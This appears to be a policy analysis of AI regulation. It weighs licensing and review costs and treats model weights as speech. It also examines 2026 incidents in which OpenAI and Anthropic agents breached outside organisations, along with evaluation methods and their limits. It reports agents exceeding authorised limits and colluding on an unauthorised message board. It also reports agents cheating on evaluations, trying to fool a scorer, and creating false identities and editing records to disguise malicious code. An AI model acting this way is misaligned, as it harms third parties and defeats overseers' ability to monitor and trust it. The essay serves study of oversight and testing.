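Suppose a review costs a developer $10 million in staff time and lost sales. That is 0.05 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 10 per cent for one that takes in $100 million. Chilson (2025), of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told a House subcommittee that overregulation was the biggest threat to competition in AI. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout argues that even a voluntary review could come to work like a licence, favour established firms and give a future administration leverage over developers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that having many developers is also better for security, because if thousands of products depend on one model, a flaw in it exposes them all, much as computer worms once spread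 through Microsoft Windows.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Stanford HAI's summary of the paper, says licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear standards for who must apply and how to test models, which could take years to set up. Licensing might also hinder useful safety research and leave a few rich companies in control of the market.

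Guha and colleagues found that disclosure, registration and auditing have many of the same problems, so their work also counts against the lighter rules that Narayanan and Kapoor support. But Guha and colleagues think good design can reduce these problems, so their work supports preparing inspection carefully more than giving it up.

A high threshold addresses most of the complaint about cost, because a company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can probably pay for a review. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating large developers as companies, as American law does with insurers, instead of regulating particular models or uses. That would spare start-ups and could also cover internal use, but it would not remove Stout's worry about political leverage.

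Complying with rules on uses also costs money, and thousands of hospitals, banks and employers pay it instead of a few developers. Such rules can also be too broad. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a law labelling all of insurance "high-risk" would treat software that reads scanned forms the same as software that decides claims.

### Model weights as speech

After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower law that covers people who knowingly help someone commit a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan cite this episode, and the government's failed attempt to restrict encryption software in the same decade, as reasons to be wary of controlling what people may publish.

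Another argument for regulating uses is constitutional. Researchers study weights, adapt them and pass them on, so publishing them is arguably speech. Requiring a developer to get an agency's permission first looks like a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication, which American courts very rarely allow. Under Gottheimer's bill, an NSA recommendation to keep a model's weights private could face this objection.

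The precedents are mixed. In *Bernstein*, the court withdrew its ruling in favour of the mathematician. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another federal appeal court agreed that computer code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A judge could apply the same reasoning to weights that help people write cyberattacks. The objection is weaker for a company that keeps its weights private and sells access, because it is providing a service without publishing anything. The objection therefore most protects open-weight releases, for which review before release matters most.

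Disclosure duties could also face lawsuits. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, warns that a court might strike down the bill's transparency rules but leave in place its ban on similar state laws. Developers would then have fewer duties than if Congress had done nothing.

### Facts and values

Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers could check, such as how many DNA sellers screen their orders, how long water systems take to install a patch, and what a review costs a small developer. If most sellers screened their orders and most water systems installed patches within days, the case for holding models back would be weaker.

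People can also agree on policy while disagreeing about AI itself. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim but suggests they may be right about policy, because avoiding slowing defenders down is even more important when the technology is this unusual.

No amount of evidence would settle some other disagreements. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises Thierer's similar default, which is to let people experiment unless there is a concrete, near-term threat. Supporters of compulsory review put more weight on the people who never agreed to take the risk, such as patients whose hospital loses its records.

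Even if both sides agreed that a month's review of every frontier model would prevent one serious attack every ten years, Thierer could still think it wrong to delay dozens of harmless models for that, while Gottheimer could think preventing the attack was well worth a month's delay.

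## Do developers find and report dangers on their own?

A month's delay for compulsory inspection is easier to justify if developers miss dangers or keep quiet about them. Inspection would have little benefit if they already catch their models' misbehaviour early, warn the people affected and hold a model back when something looks wrong. There was little evidence either way until 2026, when agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computers. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The companies, one of their victims and the Australian government have since released enough dates to show how long each step took.

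### Five incidents

| Incident | Stage | Who brought it to light | When others learned of it | Days from event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | Testing | Anthropic | Public: 30 July | About 90 to 120 for the earliest |
| An OpenAI agent gets into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 19 June | Training or testing | OpenAI, in a later review | Agency: 10 September. Public: 24 September | 83 to the agency, 97 to the public |
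| OpenAI agents reach non-public bushfire data in New South Wales, June | Training or testing | OpenAI, in the same review | State government: about 1 October. Public: 2 October | About 90 to 120 |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Testing | Hugging Face, without knowing whose agents they were | Public: 16 July. OpenAI's role: Hugging Face on 20 July, public on 21 July | 5 to the first notice, 10 to OpenAI's |
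| An OpenAI agent gets past internet restrictions and queries an outside chatbot, 20 September | Training | OpenAI | Public: by 25 September | 5 at most |

The Hugging Face dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026. Most of the Medicare dates come from government emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, covers New South Wales. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers the Anthropic breaches, and the Press Trust of India reported the September case.

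Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, put the Medicare delay at 84 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. He counted from 18 June, the American date on which the agent got in, to 10 September, an Australian date. The delay is 83 days if both dates are Australian.

The damage varied. At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In the Anthropic cases, one model, Mythos 5, published harmful software that ran on 15 systems. OpenAI has found no sign that its agent saw anyone's medical records in Australia. None of the five incidents involved a customer, which matters for any review timed to a model's release.

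### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents that were supposed to work alone exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test of hacking ability and advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked an internal server offline, and the next day responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut the server down, closed the security gaps they knew about and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

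That was about six weeks after the first sighting. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' messages or understand what they meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) explains that the company caught the intruders itself, largely with the help of its own AI. It had also gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate came only on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and concerned what agents were doing inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI might well have found the connection without Hugging Face's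 notice, but only after the break-in was over.

OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts, but its staff did not connect them or did not think them serious enough to stop a test. OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. It had switched them off to measure the models' full abilities. That is a good reason not to block a model's actions during a test, but hardly a reason to run the test without a second monitoring system and a person ready to stop it.

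### What the search afterwards found

After the attack, OpenAI began searching its records for other cases. The search covers about 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes) and billions of agent runs, and costs more than $500,000 a day. By 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

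A hundred notices are not a hundred break-ins. OpenAI has found nothing worse than the Hugging Face attack, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, and some of the Australian cases were minor. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of each:

- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get around access controls and failed. What they did download appears to have been public already.
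- At a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a model's requests to a public mapping tool returned technical settings and logs, but no individual's crime record.
- In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve summary survey statistics from a health agency. Whether those were meant to be private is unclear.

The search is the best evidence that a developer can find problems nobody else would. OpenAI agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might never have become known without its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). To find such a case, a government inspector would have needed the same logs and probably the same AI tools to read them.

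But OpenAI started looking only after another company made an attack public. Six months of searching at the present rate would cost about $90 million, and anything the search finds will embarrass the company or could lead to a lawsuit. A smaller developer might not be able to afford the search, and a less scrupulous one would have strong reasons not to start it.

### Ninety-seven days in Australia

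An OpenAI model was supposed to use published statistics to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. Instead, it got into non-public files on a portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It also ran commands and wrote files of its own.

Albanese's announcement came 97 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its model had done. It had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, then took another 29 days to email the agency. The Australian government took the remaining 14 days. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The responsible minister, Katy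 Gallagher, admitted that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes.

The 29 days are the hardest to defend. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which mentioned Medicare. The framework puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track". This makes some sense, because announcing a flaw before the victim has fixed it helps other attackers. But that is a reason to delay the public notice, and the agency needed to know about the flaw before it could fix it.

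The email also told the agency that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. That was wrong, or at least out of date within three weeks. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the apology it published on 28 September, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, according to the text carried by IT-Online. An agency that trusted the email would have had less reason to change its passwords.

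OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian inquiry on 6 October that the response was "not good enough" and that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he promised immediate notice in future and said OpenAI would support a legal duty to report breaches. The New South Wales case suggests that the company had already begun reporting sooner. It found that breach on 29 September and told the state government after a 48-hour review, whereas it took at least 29 days in the Medicare case.

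OpenAI told Hugging Face about its link to the attack on the day it made the connection, and told the public a day later. By then Hugging Face had announced the attack and law enforcement knew of it, so staying silent would have been risky. In the Medicare case, nobody outside OpenAI knew, and the company took a month to give notice. Two cases are too few to prove that OpenAI hurries only when it expects to be found out, and by August it had far more records to go through, which may explain the delay. Still, a legal reporting deadline would matter most when nobody outside the company knows about an incident. Australia's government is planning AI safety legislation for 2027.

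### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

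METR had more access than outside researchers usually get, including about 1,300 full transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. It also reached a somewhat different view of the cause. OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking online for answers to their test questions, while METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not stop a model that is trying to deceive the scorer.

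However, OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the sightings in May. It also didn't cover how OpenAI had handled the warnings or whether the company's planned fixes would work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says any other important removals are noted there. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

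METR was also unusually frank about the pressure it felt. Its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, and they say this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR charged no fee, but it had to worry about losing access, much as Gujarat's auditors had to worry about losing a fee.

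One reader, commenting on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "demanding these extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted a law requiring companies to submit to a neutral investigation once an incident passed a set level of severity. METR had made a milder request in July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It asked companies to log all such incidents and have independent researchers examine the worst, or at least review the company's own findings.

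### Pauses and a cancelled release

Developers have a better record of pausing or stopping work than of finding or reporting problems, at least since July 2026. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack on 25 July. In August it announced that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It stopped more work in late September. The Press Trust of India links that pause to the agent that queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press links it to agents that probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

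OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October, after it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* also reports the cancellation. This is the strongest example of restraint in the record, because the company found the problem before any customer had the model and gave up the sales without a regulator making it do so.

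Anthropic stopped outside testing of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model called Muse over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

Before Hugging Face, OpenAI had resumed work much sooner, restarting its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server. The later pauses came when Congress, the press and at least one foreign government were watching, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do about a problem that only its own staff knew of. Each company also decided how long to stop and whether its fixes were good enough. Outsiders can see that a product has not launched, but they cannot easily tell whether a training run has stopped.

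### Anthropic drops its pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic loosened the best-known advance pledge to pause AI development. Such a pledge should be more reliable than a pause decided under pressure, because a company can make it before knowing what it will have to give up. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the rewritten policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

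The exception is in effect based on the competition argument for compulsory inspection, that a careful developer that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. But it applies in most situations where a pause would matter. When two developers are a few weeks apart, neither has a significant lead, so neither would have to stop, however worried both were.

The news site Transformer overstated the change in its headline, *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic can still pause when it wants to, and it paused some of its training six months after the report. But it no longer promises to pause, so customers and governments can't point to a rule that specifies when it must.

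### Incidents nobody has reported

The table contains only incidents that somebody found and disclosed. The number of publicly known incidents is the number that happened, multiplied by the share the developer finds and the share of those it discloses. If a developer that reported ten incidents found 80 per cent of all its incidents and disclosed every one it found, it had 12 or 13 in total. If it found only 20 per cent and disclosed half of those, it had 100.

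Counting reports is therefore a poor way to compare developers. OpenAI looks worst in the table partly because it has searched hard and published a lot. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases there, which is reassuring only to the extent that it searched as thoroughly as OpenAI. Companies missing from the table may also have had trouble. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents in which agents misbehaved, across all the major AI companies.

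The delays in the table are too short for the same reason. If an agent got into a hospital's system in June and nobody had noticed by 1 December, the delay was already more than 150 days, but no table would include it. OpenAI's search reaches back to November 2025, so some of the delays it has yet to report could be close to a year.

An inspector with legal access could stage 20 harmless break-ins on dummy systems, without telling the developer's security team, and see how many the team found and how quickly it reported them. If the team found 16, the inspector could estimate that it finds roughly 80 per cent of break-ins. The team might miss more of the real ones, since agents can act in ways no inspector would think to stage. Checking a random sample of logs would not help much. If 100 break-ins were scattered among a billion runs, a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none.

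## Can tests show that a model is dangerous?

Staged break-ins would measure how well a developer watches its models, but most government testing examines the models themselves. Testers want to know how much a model could help someone cause harm, and whether it might cause harm without being asked.

### How an evaluation runs

A test of a model's hacking ability goes roughly like this:

1. The testers choose a threat, such as an intruder who has a foothold in a company's network and wants to control all of it.
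2. They build tasks that stand for the threat, preferably ones the model cannot have seen in training, and decide in advance what counts as success.
3. They try to get the model's best performance by giving it hacking tools, clear instructions and plenty of computing power.
4. They run the tasks without safeguards to see what the model can do, and again with safeguards to see how much of that a customer could get.
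5. They compare the scores with those of earlier models and of people, ideally including people who have no model to help them.
6. They report how many attempts they made and how far luck could have moved the result.

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with 32 steps from first scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

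With only ten attempts, 3 successes would fit any true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent, if the attempts were independent. A month later a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. On those figures alone, the gain could be luck. But the newer version probably was better, because it also finished a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that simulation before.

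Small gaps between models deserve even less trust. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on AISI's hardest short hacking tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6 per cent. In April, AISI had put Mythos Preview at 73 per cent on expert-level tasks. Mythos Preview's two scores are about 4 points apart, while the gap between the two models is about 3, though the two reports may not have used quite the same tasks.

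The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once it had access to them. AISI has since been building harder simulations with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

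Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on many hacking tests, yet GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. This is a fair objection to treating a high score as a forecast of disaster. It is weaker evidence that the scores are wrong, because AISI never claimed that its tests used well-defended targets, and customers get a model with safeguards.

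### Scores that are too low or too high

A model's score depends on how hard the testers try. AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text, mostly shorter than a word) in each attempt, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit. It would probably have scored higher with a higher limit.

OpenAI's tests of Astra show how much results can depend on how a model is tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the security company Irregular gave the model 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts then had Astra attack a widely used web browser, with up to 64 helper agents and no human advice. After 29 hours it broke into a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and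 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official version.

The targets differed as well as the effort, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a government that had seen only Irregular's results might have thought Astra couldn't break into hardened systems. OpenAI decided that the model had crossed its "Critical" threshold for hacking, the highest level in its safety framework.

Scores can also be too high. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known browser flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different published flaw from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test with flaws published after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than Sol, so memorization probably explains only part of its original score.

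Models sometimes get correct answers by using clues in the test software or by cheating. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of the model worked out that only one would, because a label in the test software contained "single_true". AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers who count only correct answers will miss this, so someone has to review how the model got them.

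### What testers are allowed to see

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguished three levels of access to a model. Testers with "black-box" access can only question the model and read its answers. "Grey-box" access includes some of the model's internal signals, and "white-box" access includes all of them and the ability to retrain the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a 2026 paper by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, adds that a developer can also limit testers' time and the information they get about the model.

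| What testers get | What it adds | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, perhaps from a version that does not refuse | Finds dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards | Little, unless someone misuses the version without refusals |
| The model's written reasoning as well | Helps to tell a refusal from a real inability | Clues to how the model works |
| Some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Gives steadier scores | Outsiders could work out the model's size and design |
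| Full internals and the ability to retrain | Shows what a thief, or a user of open weights, could make the model do | Theft of the weights, or tampering |
| Records of training data, internal tests and safeguards | Helps to show whether the model had seen the questions, and whether the company picked its best results | Trade secrets, and details that help attackers |

Retraining matters most for open-weight models. In October 2026 AISI reported on developers' attempts to make open-weight protein models safer by removing dangerous material from their training data. The removal worked, but its effect did not necessarily survive further training. A tester who could question such a model but not retrain it might have judged it safe.

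Testers can be short of time as well as access. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing group, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to write new ones or to find out whether a surprising score came from the model or from a fault in the test.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to give outside testers "appropriate" access but does not define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues suggest that seeing a model's answers and basic information about it may be enough for a minor update, while full access might suit a model much more capable than its predecessor. This is sensible, but someone has to guess how capable a model is before deciding how closely to test it.

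Giving testers more access also creates more places from which a model could leak. A tester who holds a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests has what an attacker would want. A 2026 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, found no common framework for granting such access, according to the Compare the Cloud article *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

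### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Testers can have a model attack dummy computers, but they can't safely run the equivalent test with a dangerous pathogen, so most biological tests consist of questions. For one of them, OpenAI had scientists write 156 questions about laboratory procedures that had gone wrong. Astra answered 48 per cent correctly. A score of about 36 per cent would have beaten four-fifths of the experts OpenAI tested.

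Explaining why an experiment failed is easier than making it work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help people with the practical work. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory, starting in June 2025, to attempt tasks that together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the developers' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

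The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the other group (6.6 per cent). The trial found no sign that models helped people complete all three.

The trial did not show that models are useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result is consistent with anything from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold rise.

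Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the group with models, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, and people with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. They devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single model.

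The models are also out of date. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst that a frontier model could do. Better models, or users who know how to prompt them, might make more difference. A real attacker, however, would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants did not.

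Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. This trial took almost eight months from its first session to publication, so a government could not run one like it within a 30-day review. The government would have to base its decision on question sets, and use trials like this one to learn how much to trust those question sets.

### DualChem

The company Scale AI worked with the American government's CAISSI to develop DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions. Experts wrote the questions about realistic work that could serve good or bad ends, such as making a particular substance, and specialists with doctorates reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. The average model answered about half the questions correctly and the best about 67 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

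Those scores are hard to interpret without comparable scores for chemists, or for beginners with a search engine. If a beginner could find most of the same answers online, a model that scored 67 per cent would give them little extra help.

The results on safeguards are more useful. Models still answered most of the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. An answer isn't always a mistake, because a legitimate chemist might ask any of these questions. But if a model identifies a danger and this has no effect on whether it answers, it has a fault that its developer could work on.

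Scale has kept DualChem's questions private, so most outsiders cannot judge how good they are. The classified American cyber benchmark has the same drawback.

### Harm that nobody asked for

Testing whether a model would do harm unasked is harder than testing what it can do on request, because its behavior depends heavily on the situation. OpenAI said that in its own tests Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time" and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI's tests ranked the two models in the opposite order.

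AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that the real target relies on. It ran the models in full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block help with hacking) switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol.

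The two results could both be right, because Astra may respect limits in the situations OpenAI tested and ignore them in AISI's. Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that an absence of failures in its tests did not show that Astra was reliable in other settings. Anyone with only OpenAI's figures would have thought Astra much the better behaved of the two, which is a good reason to have a second tester who designs different tests. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

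Even a good test can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs on average, testers who run it 300 times have only about a 26 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour (1 − 0.999^300). For a 95 per cent chance, they would need about 3,000 runs, or 100 a day for 30 days. If customers gave the same model a million tasks a day, it would do the dangerous thing about 1,000 times a day.

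This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the chance is the same in each, and that the testers notice every occurrence. If they noticed only half, they would need about 6,000 runs. If the behaviour appeared only in situations the test left out, no number of runs would reveal it. Testers are more likely to see the behaviour if they choose situations likely to provoke it, as AISI did with Astra, but then they can't tell from the result how often it would happen in ordinary use.

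### Holes that developers closed

Government testers have had more obvious success with safeguards, because a developer can check a flaw as soon as someone reports it and then try to fix it. In July 2025 CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) explains that the testers found two flaws that they at first thought were useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a trick that takes control of the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites.

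OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the product before release but found the flaws by attacking the released version. A review that ended on launch day would have missed them, and customers may have been exposed for a short time.

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, a version of the model with some of its guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI retrained some filters and fixed settings that had let dangerous material through unchecked. By the end, AISI could still find attacks that worked against the whole system, but these required sophisticated methods and set off many warnings.

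According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company fixed two weaknesses that American testers had found and let the American and British governments test several versions of its filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a safeguard against nuclear misuse that the company developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration and the Energy Department's laboratories.

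All these accounts come from companies or agencies with an interest in making the partnerships look good, and none lists findings that a developer left unfixed. The ChatGPT Agent account is still convincing because it is detailed. But repairs to safeguards are not permanent. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method for generating attacks that work against even the best-defended systems.

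### The test that reached real people

Testing can itself cause harm. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's December 2025 announcement about AISI's first report on AI trends, stated that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Seven months later, models showed such behaviour on the open internet while AISI was testing them.

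On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that researchers had been comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. They had given the agents internet access to let them download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's Sol took the other two.

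In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that several attempts came close and that human vigilance stopped them.

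AISI had set up some of the tasks wrongly, so the agents treated going outside the permitted limits as the only way to succeed. This doesn't fully explain what happened, because in some runs they went outside the limits even with the instructions they needed. According to OpenAI, AISI had named the systems the agents could attack and some that were off limits, but had not told the agents how they could use the internet. The software developer Simon Willison thought attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and no classifiers.

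The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. AISI accepts that it did not reconsider internet access quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, so the activity continued for three days. Once the alarm went off, staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

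Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, but this is not a reliable rate of misbehaviour because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and is adding live monitoring, along with checks that each task has a permitted solution. It also plans an independent review with METR. A law requiring government testing of every frontier model would give more testers access to more versions without safeguards, so it would need to set security standards for testers as well as developers.

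### What a pass and a fail justify

Here, a model fails a test when testers find the danger they were looking for. One confirmed success at a dangerous task proves that the model can do it in those conditions, however many other attempts were unsuccessful. AISI urged organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems on the basis of three complete takeovers of a simulated network. A failed test also justifies keeping the version without safeguards from the public and testing the safeguards harder.

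Whether a dangerous test result justifies delaying a model's release depends partly on things the test does not measure, such as how many real networks resemble the simulated one used in the test and whether attackers already have an equally capable model. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models did about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, defenders have roughly four to seven months after a new closed model shows a dangerous capability before anyone can download a similarly capable model.

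A pass shows only that particular testers, with a certain budget and level of access, found no danger in one version of a model. If they saw no dangerous behaviour in 300 independent runs, they could be 95 per cent confident only that it happens in fewer than about 1 in 100 runs like those.

Whether a model passes a test also depends on where the threshold is set. Astra scored below OpenAI's thresholds on three new tests of advanced biological prediction. OpenAI based those thresholds on internal discussion, a survey of 14 outside experts and, for one threshold, a statistical baseline. It calls the thresholds preliminary and expects to change them. An official who relied on Astra's pass would in effect be relying on the judgement of OpenAI's staff and the experts they surveyed.

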